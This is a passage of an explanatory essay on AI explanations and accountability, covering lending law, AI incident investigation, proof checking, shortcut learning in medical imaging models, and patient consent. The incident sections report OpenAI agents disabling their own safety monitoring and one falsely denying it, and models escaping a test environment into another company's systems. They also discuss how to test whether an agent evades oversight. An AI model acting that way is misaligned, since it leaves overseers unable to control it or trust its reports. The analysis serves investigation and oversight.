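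A rule based on intent can discourage lenders from checking their models, because a bank that never measures its model's effect on women creates no record that it knew about that effect. Such a rule is also hard to apply to language models. In the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 approved slightly more loans when the application linked the applicant to a minority religion. If a bank used such a model, comparing matched applications could prove that religion affected approvals, but perhaps nobody at the bank would have intended that. Courts will have to decide whether that counts as treating people differently because of their religion.

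Lenders still have reasons to test. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, notes that people can still bring disparate impact claims about mortgages under the Fair Housing Act. That act wouldn't cover Dana's car loan, but her state's law might. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule, and courts may read the credit statute differently from the CFPB. NCLC argues that the statute's phrase "on the basis of" supports disparate impact claims, because the Supreme Court read the same phrase that way in *Griggs*.

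### When an agent denies what it did

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work. One of them then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

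The false denial does not settle this, because an agent might write the same sentence if it was concealing its action, had lost track of its earlier steps, or was writing what a finished job report usually contains. Asking it for its motive would only produce another explanation that someone has to check. The company can still establish what happened, because the code's change history would show the removal whatever the agent wrote.

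Investigators need different records for different questions. The table draws mainly on *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) and adds a row about what people knew.

| Question | Records that can answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Its commands and their results, with times |
| What had people told it to do? | The developer's standing instructions and the user's requests |
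| What else influenced it? | The files, web pages and tool outputs that it received |
| What was it able to do? | Its permissions, and how it got them |
| Which system was it? | The exact version, its settings and a log of recent changes |
| What did people know beforehand? | Alerts, earlier incident reports, and who had read them |

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) propose to also record every change to the agent's memory, in case an attacker tampered with it, and which agent delegated work to which. An agent's written reasoning can also suggest where to look, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it may be unfaithful.

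These records help divide responsibility among people. If the user told the agent to remove the monitor, the user bears much of the responsibility. If the user gave an ordinary instruction and the agent had permission to switch off its own monitor, it is fairer to look first at whoever granted that permission. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that activity logs can tie an agent's behaviour to specific choices by its user. The logs can also protect a programmer who took the agent's word from becoming a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over.

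Dated alerts show what people could have known. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. "We didn't know" is a much weaker excuse after such an alert, at least for those whose job was to read it. OpenAI said in October that it had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, so the next case would be hard to call unforeseeable.

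Investigators can also learn something about the agent's motive, or whatever it has in place of one, by rerunning the task with the same version and settings. Suppose the agent removes the monitor in 30 of 100 runs with the original instruction, but in only 1 of 100 when the instruction says to leave monitoring alone. In that case, unclear wording contributed to the incident. To check whether the agent was evading oversight, investigators could replace the monitor with a harmless component that is equally in the way. If the agent removes both equally often, eagerness to finish the job is the better explanation. If it removes the monitor far more often, that points to evasion, which is a more serious problem for the company than a badly worded instruction. Engineers will also need these results to repair the fault.

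All of this depends on trustworthy records. An agent that can edit its own log can make the log as unreliable as its denial, so the log should be stored where the agent cannot change it. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores none of their data, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible.

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which must be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker who corrupts an agent gradually may go unnoticed for longer than that. The act also doesn't specify that logs must cover tool use, memory changes or delegation. Providers of high-risk systems have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the logging duties until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, a provider may have to report an incident without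 having been required to keep the logs that would show who was responsible.

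## Finding and correcting errors

When OpenAI's agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it, the code's change history was enough to show that something had gone wrong. The company still had to work out when its agents might do this again and how to stop them. Engineers who deal with errors have to detect them, predict when they will recur, and prevent them. A false explanation does more harm in some of these tasks than in others.

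| Job | What must be true | Level needed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that one output is wrong | The output fails a sound check | None, if someone can check the output itself |
| Predict where else the system will fail | Inputs of a certain type lead to the error | Behaviour |
| Change the system so that the error stops | The repair acts on what produces the error | Behaviour for a change to the data, mechanism for a change inside the model |

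A faithful list of factors helps with the last two jobs because engineers can use it to choose what to vary, but they still have to test what happens when they do.

### Checking the output instead of the explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was that it carried the 1. It actually used a different method, but the explanation is still a valid argument that the sum is 95, and anyone can check it without knowing what the model did.

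Mathematical proofs work in the same way on a larger scale. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems, written by what OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an internal frontier model. According to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps and accepted rules. No mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on, and Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a way around this "trust bottleneck".

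A proof that passes checking is correct even if the model guessed the answer and worked backwards, as Claude did with the trigonometry problem. Reaching a diagnosis that way would be alarming.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. None of the three came with Lean code. Lean would have rejected a proof with the wrong sign in a step that mattered.

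Someone still has to check that the code proves what the paper claims. The Xena post, quoted by the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would have wrongly assumed that it proved the conjecture.

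Finding the sign error also led to corrections in the manuscripts but not in the model. The error's effect on two other papers could be traced because mathematical papers state which results they use. But OpenAI can't predict from these papers on which problems the model will next get a sign wrong. To do that, it would need error rates for different types of problem. Alternatively, it could leave the model unchanged and require checkable code for every result.

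### Repairing an X-ray model

Few decisions can be proven right when they are made. If a model finds pneumonia in a chest X-ray, a doctor may learn only from later tests whether it was right. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a real model for this task that relied on hospital-specific markers in the images. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the model could predict the disease from the markers instead of the lungs.

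Suppose engineers have a model like this, trained on X-rays from two hospitals, North and South. Of 500 test patients at North, 400 have pneumonia, compared with 50 of 500 at South. Each hospital prints its own marker in the corner of its X-rays. The model gets 848 of the 1,000 patients right, and the engineers want to improve it.

The engineers ask for an explanation and get a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that supposedly mattered. It highlights the lower lung. A radiologist finds this plausible, so the engineers conclude that the model uses the right part of the image but misclassifies faint shadows. They collect more X-rays from both hospitals, in the usual proportions, and retrain the model. The marker predicts pneumonia as well in the new images as it did in the old ones, so the model continues to use it.

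A faithful explanation would have pointed to the marker. The engineers would then have collected equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from each hospital, so that the marker no longer predicted anything, and retrained the model on those. These invented results show how the two repairs might turn out:

| | Before | After the lung repair | After the marker repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all 1,000 patients | 848 | 860 | 844 |
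| Correct, of 100 healthy patients at North | 10 | 12 | 84 |
| Correct, of 50 sick patients at South | 5 | 6 | 42 |
| "Healthy" answers at South that change to "pneumonia" with North's marker | 91% | 89% | 2% |

Judging repairs by overall accuracy favours the wrong one, because the marker matches the correct answer for most patients. The engineers could see 12 more correct answers and conclude that the repair had worked, even though the model still missed 44 of the 50 sick patients at South.

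The last row shows the mistake. To get it, the engineers take X-rays from South that the model called healthy, replace the marker with North's, and run the model again. The lungs are the same, so the answer should be too. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) uses almost the same test, called the spurious score. The score measures how often adding an irrelevant cue to an image changes the model's answer to the class that goes with that cue. The paper counts a model as relying on the cue if the score is above 0.85, and as free of it if the score is below 0.1.

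This retest can also mislead. Suppose the engineers black out the corner of every image. Swapping the markers would then leave the model's output unchanged, because the markers are hidden. But North's scanner may also produce darker images, and the retrained model could use the darkness instead. The second and third rows of the table would show this, since they count real patients who break the pattern. Images from a hospital that supplied no training data would be an even better test.

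The engineers shouldn't judge the repair by asking for a new explanation. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, tried to reduce stereotyping in a model that reads human rights cases and predicts which rights the applicants say were violated. In all five training runs, the words the explanations picked out became worse at reproducing the model's prediction on their own. The gap between demographic groups did not shrink. Someone who saw only that the explanations had changed might have thought the repair had reduced bias.

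### Heat maps of a network that knows nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the model at all, and found one possible reason why a map could highlight the lung when the model uses the marker.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of the heat maps used to explain an image network's output. The first replaces the numbers the network has learned with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redraws the heat map at each stage. A fully randomised network retains nothing it learned about birds, so its map of a bird photograph should differ from the original network's. The second test shuffles the labels on the training images and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, this network did no better than guessing.

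Two methods passed, GradCAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Two others, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. On a chest X-ray, a map like that would probably trace the ribs and lungs whatever the model relied on.

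A third group of methods produced maps that would have misled anyone who judged them by eye. With integrated gradients, for example, the bird was still visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers. But the map also shows which pixels count for and against the answer, and that pattern lost its relation to the original almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes the check depends on the task. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop passed on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. So engineers should run the check on their own model and X-rays instead of looking up a method's result on bird photographs. Failing the check is a good reason to reject a map for repair work, but passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

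### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

The 2022 study addressed the more practical question of whether an engineer who had never heard of the hospital marker would discover it from the explanations. The researchers trained networks that they knew to be faulty. For a network that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the images of all children who had not reached puberty. They also used stripes and a blurred background as cues, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

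The researchers then scored each heat map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the faulty network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, but maps from a clean network that ignored the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For dogs, the clean network's plain gradient map scored higher (0.76) than the faulty network's (0.71). Engineers who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned little about whether the network used it.

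Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps gave no reliable warning on images without the tag, although their figures are less clear-cut. For three of the four methods, the hand maps of faulty and clean networks were only weakly similar, with scores from 0.35 to 0.39, so the fault did change the maps. But an engineer usually has no clean network for comparison, and wouldn't know from a slightly odd map to look for a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this.

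The same 2022 study tested whether people would notice the problem. 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among those who had not been warned about irrelevant cues, the median rating of a faulty classifier was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of the three types of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject it. Among those who had been warned, only users of a method called TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user supplies, so someone has to think of the tag first.

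These studies used older networks and passive heat maps, while more recent tools actively search for cues. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested one such tool by planting five irrelevant sounds in training recordings. The models learned four of them as shortcuts. The tool described three of these clearly, but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on models without a shortcut. These results are much better than those from 2022, though planted sounds may be easier to find than natural ones.

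Errors in image models are still difficult to find. Delzer and Bender tried a method that groups heat maps, hoping to bring together images the model treats alike. They had arranged a set of tissue slides so that each hospital's colour tint predicted cancer, but the method grouped some slides by a black bar that appeared on a few of them. With photographs of faces, where sex predicted hair colour, it grouped people by the background. The background may have been a real accidental pattern in the data, but engineers who stopped there would have left the main fault in place.

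A cue can also predict the right answer without the model using it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built a system to tell the difference in models that classify text:

1. A language model reads training examples and suggests superficial patterns, each written as a small program that can search the data.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label.
3. Another language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning.
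4. If the classifier's probability for that label falls clearly, it was relying on the pattern.

One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, the classifier BERT relied on nine and the related RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, although it raised the odds of contradiction about tenfold. In film reviews, the classifier relied on none of the 13 patterns the system tested. A repair aimed at such unused patterns left accuracy almost unchanged, moving it from 92.07% to 91.85%. Repairs aimed at patterns that BERT did use raised its accuracy by up to 12.58 points on a test designed to defeat such shortcuts.

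The edits kept the right label in 94 of the 100 cases the researchers audited, but they often removed several patterns at once, which makes each look more influential than it is. The system can find only cues that someone can write as a small program, so it misses cues such as a writer's style.

Explanations that miss such cues can still help with the other jobs. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites evidence that explanations help clinicians notice wrong outputs (see the next section). It also cites a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs. This is a fair defence of using explanations to notice and predict errors, at least in ordinary cases. It doesn't support the lung repair, because a doctor could predict most of the X-ray model's answers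 from the lungs without ever suspecting the marker.

### Repair by trial and error

Engineers often fix systems without knowing what caused the fault. They restart a server, try a different setting or retrain a model, and keep whatever works. If that is good enough, a faithful explanation might seem unnecessary.

Some errors can be corrected without knowing how the model makes them. A training method called Group DRO gives extra weight to whichever group of examples the model gets most wrong. On the tissue slides, Delzer and Bender found that it raised accuracy in the worst group from 9.2% to 53.9%. But somebody had to sort the slides by hospital first, which meant knowing that the hospital mattered, though not how it affected the model. On a set of ovarian follicle images, the method raised the average accuracy across groups from 72.5% to 79.2% with correct group labels, but only to 73.5%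 with labels from the heat-map method.

The repair method that most often did best combines testing with an explanation that someone can check. It makes a small change to an image that reverses the model's answer, and an expert then judges whether the right answer has changed too. In one example, the model switched from "not smiling" to "smiling" because a watermark had become darker, although the mouth was the same. The method then adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. It had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests, but a model trained on balanced data took the expert's place, and a busy human might do worse. A repaired model still needs retesting, because on one version of the tissue slides the method lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

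Repairs inside the model depend more on identifying the cause correctly. One method that Delzer and Bender tested looks for a direction in the network's internal state that represents the cue, and removes that direction. If the direction is wrong, the model may still use the cue, or the repair may delete information the model needs for a correct diagnosis.

Trial and error works when failures are frequent and easy to see, the tests resemble real use, and a bad repair is easy to undo. In the tissue slide case, the test didn't resemble real use. The uncorrected model got 99% right on the slides the researchers used to choose between versions, because the tint predicted cancer there too, but it got 55.3% on a balanced set.

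Small groups can also make a useless repair look successful. The slides for choosing between versions included only two from each rare group. If a useless repair leaves the model with a 10% chance of being right on each of these, it will get both right 1% of the time. Engineers who try 20 such repairs have an 18% chance that at least one gets a perfect score by luck (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18), and they will keep that one.

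OpenAI could face the same problem with its agents. Suppose that telling an agent to leave the monitor alone stops almost all of the removals. If the agent was only too eager to finish, it may need no other repair. But if it tends to evade oversight, it might obey and switch off the activity log instead. The company would see the monitor problem apparently fixed and the incident count falling. To find the remaining fault, its engineers would have to test the agent with forms of oversight that the instruction doesn't mention.

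## Obtaining a patient's consent and advising the clinician

A patient can't undo an operation the way engineers can usually undo a bad repair. Before she agrees to one, her doctor has to tell her enough to decide whether to have it, when, and whether an alternative would suit her better. If an AI system recommended the operation, the doctor must first decide how far to trust the recommendation, and a false explanation of it can mislead both doctor and patient.

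### What the doctor has to disclose

In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old with back pain, had spinal surgery. His surgeon, William Spence, had not told him that it carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day, and within hours he could not move his legs. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant. The court said they must also describe the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment.

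The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, partly because she thought most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would care about it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would.

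Neither court required an explanation of how the treatment works. Spence could have met his duty by mentioning the 1% risk, without explaining how the operation relieves pain. Consent law therefore doesn't normally require a doctor's explanation to be faithful to the underlying mechanism, and it would be odd to require this of a machine's explanation.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

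In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus. Opponents of requiring explainability often point to treatments whose mechanism is partly or wholly unknown. Doctors prescribe lithium, metformin and acetaminophen, and perform gastric bypass operations, because trials show these treatments work. The leaflet in the box lists a drug's side effects, and patients can consent on that basis.

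Blackman and Veerapen add a comparison with diagnosis. Doctors call a disease *idiopathic* when nobody knows its cause, and they diagnose some conditions only by ruling out everything else. They still treat patients with these conditions, and Blackman and Veerapen found nothing in the literature suggesting that such patients can't give informed consent.

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case of this kind in 2019. He argued that medical theories about causes are often wrong, so careful testing is a better guide than a satisfying explanation. A hospital that picks a less accurate system because doctors can understand it will miss more diseases. Critics reply that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors use its output well.

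London discusses a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to become severely ill. They did better because hospitals gave them intensive care. Many people treat this as a warning against opaque models, but London replies that the model correctly predicted what happens under normal care. With data on treatments, it would also have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He is right about the prediction, but a doctor who did not know that asthma patients' low risk depended on intensive care might send one home. The doctor needs to know what the prediction means, and the developer can explain that once for all patients.

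These arguments support leaving the mechanism out, but not making one up. A doctor who prescribes lithium can say that nobody fully understands how it works, and a doctor who calls a condition "idiopathic" is openly acknowledging that its cause is unknown. An AI system that gives a false reason hides the same kind of ignorance.

The lithium comparison also has a weakness, which one publication in the review points out. The doctor may not know how lithium works, but she knows which facts about her patient made her prescribe it. If the trials had included few people of his age or ethnicity, she might decide not to prescribe it. When an opaque system recommends a treatment, she may not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. Other writers in the review say that patients need this information too, because they have to weigh the recommendation against their own values.

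Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the system's training data without any explanation of its output. They also argue that a doctor who has other grounds for the treatment can explain those to the patient, while one who has none cannot judge the system's explanation and has to rely on its test results.

The second half of the dilemma does not hold in every case. A doctor who cannot choose between two treatments on her own may still know that a scan was blurred, or that a patient's age gives a misleading picture of his health. She can use that knowledge only if she knows that the scan or the age affected the recommendation.

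### When the doctor's interests matter

Consent law sometimes covers the motive behind a recommendation. In 1976 John Moore, who had leukaemia, went to the UCLA medical centre. His doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen, a standard treatment for the disease. According to Moore's lawsuit, Golde had already arranged to use parts of the spleen for research. Golde later helped to patent a cell line grown from Moore's cells and made money from it.

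In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court rejected Moore's claim that he still owned the cells, but let him sue over consent. It held that a doctor must disclose any research or financial interest, unrelated to the patient's health, that may affect the doctor's medical judgement. This duty applies even if there is a sound medical reason for the operation.

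The duty is a practical way to deal with confabulation because it doesn't depend on proof that the interest changed the doctor's advice. Golde might have sincerely believed that he was thinking only of Moore's health, and nobody could easily have shown otherwise. But he knew about his research plans and could have disclosed them, and Moore could then have decided whether to get a second opinion.

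The people who set up an AI system may have their own interests in what it recommends. Suppose a hospital adjusts a system to recommend the operations that pay best. The system's explanation might cite each patient's scan and never mention the adjustment. A surgeon who shares in the extra income would probably have to disclose that interest under *Moore*. However, the court placed the duty on the treating doctor, not on the companies involved, so a patient might never hear about a software vendor's interest if the surgeon doesn't know about it.

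### One consultation

Suppose Marta, who is 40, has a brain aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery) that has not burst. Her hospital's AI system recommends surgery, and its explanation cites the aneurysm's irregular outline on the scan. The surgeon repeats this explanation to Marta.

The recommendation really depended on her age. The system still recommends surgery if someone reruns it with a smooth outline, but it recommends against surgery if they change her age to 75 and leave the scan alone.

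These invented figures show why age could matter so much. The aneurysm has a 0.25% chance each year of killing or seriously disabling Marta. Surgery would remove that danger but has a 4% chance of doing the same harm. If she lives another 40 years, her risk without surgery is 1 − 0.9975⁴⁰, or about 9.5%. For someone with ten years left, it is about 2.5%, less than the 4% risk of surgery.

| What the surgeon tells Marta or implies | True? |
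|---|---|
| Surgery has a 4% risk of death or serious disability | Yes |
| Without surgery, the risk over 40 years is about 9.5% | Yes |
| She could have regular scans instead | Yes |
| The system recommended surgery because of the outline | No |
| If a second radiologist finds the outline smooth, the system may change its advice | No |
| Her aneurysm is unusually dangerous, so she shouldn't wait | No |

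The first three statements are the kind that *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* require. But the last is also about risk, because waiting is one of Marta's alternatives. A false explanation can therefore breach the ordinary duty of disclosure, even where no law requires an explanation of the system.

Whether it changes Marta's choice depends on what she wants and on facts that the system doesn't have:

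- *She wants the best chance of a long life.* She should choose surgery whichever reason she hears.
- *She would like to wait a year, until her daughter finishes school.* Waiting adds a risk of about 1 in 400, which she might accept. But if she thinks that her aneurysm has a dangerous shape, she may have the operation next week.
- *She has a heart condition and probably has ten years to live.* The system does not know this and has treated her age as a sign that she has decades ahead. Her risk without surgery is really about 2.5%, so she should probably refuse the operation.

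In the third case, a faithful list of factors would help most. If the surgeon said the system recommended surgery because Marta was young, either of them might see at once that her heart condition mattered. Nobody would make that connection from a remark about the aneurysm's outline.

The surgeon could also manage without an explanation. If she told Marta the risk of leaving the aneurysm alone for one year (0.25%), ten years (2.5%) and 40 years (9.5%), Marta could decide correctly in all three cases. London is right here that accurate risks can replace an explanation. But they must fit the patient's own question, and a single lifetime figure would not have been enough.

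If the surgeon wants to give the patient the system's reason, she should first ask someone to rerun the system with the cited finding changed. Otherwise she can say, "The system recommends surgery, but we haven't checked why. Here is why I agree with it." The reasons she then gives must be her actual reasons for agreeing.

### What explanations do for clinicians

Marta's surgeon could also make a mistake. She knows that being young is a reason to operate, so if she thinks the system relied on the outline, she may treat Marta's age as an extra reason for surgery and count it twice. To combine the system's advice with her own judgement, she needs to know which facts that advice already takes into account.

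Babic and co-authors argued in 2021 that post-hoc explanations of medical AI are "fool's gold", because they rationalize an output without helping anyone understand it. Ghassemi and co-authors argued the same year that even a true account of how a system reached its output would not show that the output was right. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) replies to both.

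Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what the system did, but they point out that idealised scientific models are useful too. They repeat Zerilli and colleagues' double-standard argument, and suggest combining the explanations with information about who built the system, how they tested it and where it is known to fail. A doctor could then justify her own decision even if the explanation could not justify the system's output.

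In a note, they concede that insincere justifications are a poor guide to action, a point that matters more for patients. Just as the prisoner might earn a diploma that makes no difference, Marta might pay for a second scan that wouldn't change the system's advice.

Their best evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 113 US radiologists each looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. All of them saw an AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lesions found and the share of healthy images cleared, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with both.

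Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from correctly clearing more healthy images. The figures imply that radiologists cleared about 68% of these without the heat map and 77% with it, or about four fewer false alarms among 43 images. That would spare some people a needless CT scan, but the heat map did not help patients whose lesions radiologists would have missed without it.

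Hatherley and colleagues quote Senoner and colleagues' conclusion that experts with heat maps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Both parts were true of Siemens factory workers who inspected circuit boards in a parallel experiment. Only the first was true of the radiologists:

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists followed correct AI output | 72.4% | 82.1% |
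| Radiologists overruled wrong AI output | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Factory workers followed correct AI output | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers overruled wrong AI output | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The AI was wrong on only about five of the 50 X-rays, so the radiologists may have overruled it less often by chance. But the heat maps seem to have helped them mainly by increasing their trust in a system that was right 90% of the time. A convincing heat map unrelated to the score might have had the same effect, and the experiment can't rule this out because it had no group with fake heat maps.

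The benefit would also shrink if the AI were less reliable. At the rates in the table, heat maps raised the radiologists' share of correct answers by about 8 percentage points. If the AI had been wrong on half the images, the gain at the same rates would have been only 1.4 points.

Other studies have found no significant gain in accuracy from adding an explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% with a heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI support raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations did not significantly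 increase it further. The explanations did increase trust and confidence, which is worrying because more confidence without more accuracy may make a doctor less willing to listen to a patient's doubts.

Some studies can't show what the explanation contributed. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted whether lung cancer patients would respond to treatment. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% when they received both the model's prediction and a SHAP explanation, but the prediction alone might have produced that improvement.

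Doctors can rely too much on AI even when it gives no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms and told them the ratings came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

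A reassuring explanation can add to this problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust generally matched how good the AI was. In three of those, clinicians still sometimes relied on it too much, especially when they found the explanation very reassuring or were short of time. In *Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making* (2022), an explainable AI made little difference to dental students' overall accuracy. But on one difficult tooth, where the AI wrongly reported bone loss between the roots, students who had its help were more likely to make the same error.

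Hatherley and colleagues suggest ways to reduce over-reliance, such as making doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Recording a judgement is probably more useful, because it also documents what the doctor thought independently.

The evidence supports a limited use of post-hoc explanations. If a hospital finds that its radiologists do better with heat maps on images like the ones they normally see, it can use the maps without first proving that they are faithful. But this result doesn't entitle a doctor to tell a patient that the highlighted area was the reason for the AI's recommendation.

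### Telling patients that AI was involved

Current disclosure rules mostly require doctors and hospitals to say whether they used AI, not why the AI recommended something. Under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, patients must be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025 goes further and requires disclosure whenever AI plays a part in a patient's care. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, describe these rules and add that the AI Act's main requirements for medical devices start only in August 2028. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act can cover emergency triage but not most medical devices.

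A hospital in Rome would therefore have to tell Marta that it had used AI, but it could still give her the false reason about the outline. Knowing that AI was involved would at least let her ask whether anyone had checked the explanation.

Santangelo and colleagues would tie disclosure to how much the AI affects the decision. A background program that sorts the day's scans might need no separate consent. When AI shapes a diagnosis or treatment choice, they want the patient to hear the AI's estimate, its uncertainty and the doctor's independent opinion. The patient should also be able to ask for an assessment made without AI.

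Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, propose a consent procedure that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The doctor says in one sentence that an AI system will assist and that a human remains responsible. The patient then gets a short label describing the system's purpose and limits, such as lower reliability for people over 75, and explains in her own words what the AI adds. Li and colleagues have not yet tested this procedure on patients. The label would help people decide how far to trust the system, but Marta would not learn from it that her age had determined the recommendation.

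### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. The system can choose only among approved creams and gels, and it must turn away people with severe acne. Utah relies mainly on doctors' reviews of the prescriptions, not on explanations from the system.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, covering 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself, and a doctor reviews its decisions afterwards each day. After that, doctors check a sample every week.

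The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a somewhat different schedule, in which two doctors approve each prescription during the first stage. To move on, the company must show at least 95% agreement between the doctors and the AI, and no missed "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that must block a prescription. Later audits cover at least 10% of cases each month. If a patient has a severe reaction, the system may no longer prescribe on its own, and doctors must again review everything.

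These checks can replace an explanation because the treatments are mild and a patient can stop using a cream that doesn't work. She has little need to know why the system chose one cream over another, as long as she hears about the side effects and the alternatives. She can also ask for a free video consultation with a doctor at any time. The hard stops are fixed rules, so if one blocks a prescription, the company can give a faithful reason by naming the rule.

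However, reviewing doctors who see the AI's choice before making their own may agree with it too easily, as Dratsch's radiologists did. Utah would learn more if some of them chose a treatment before seeing the AI's. Agreement also doesn't prove a treatment is right, because the doctors and the AI could make the same mistake.

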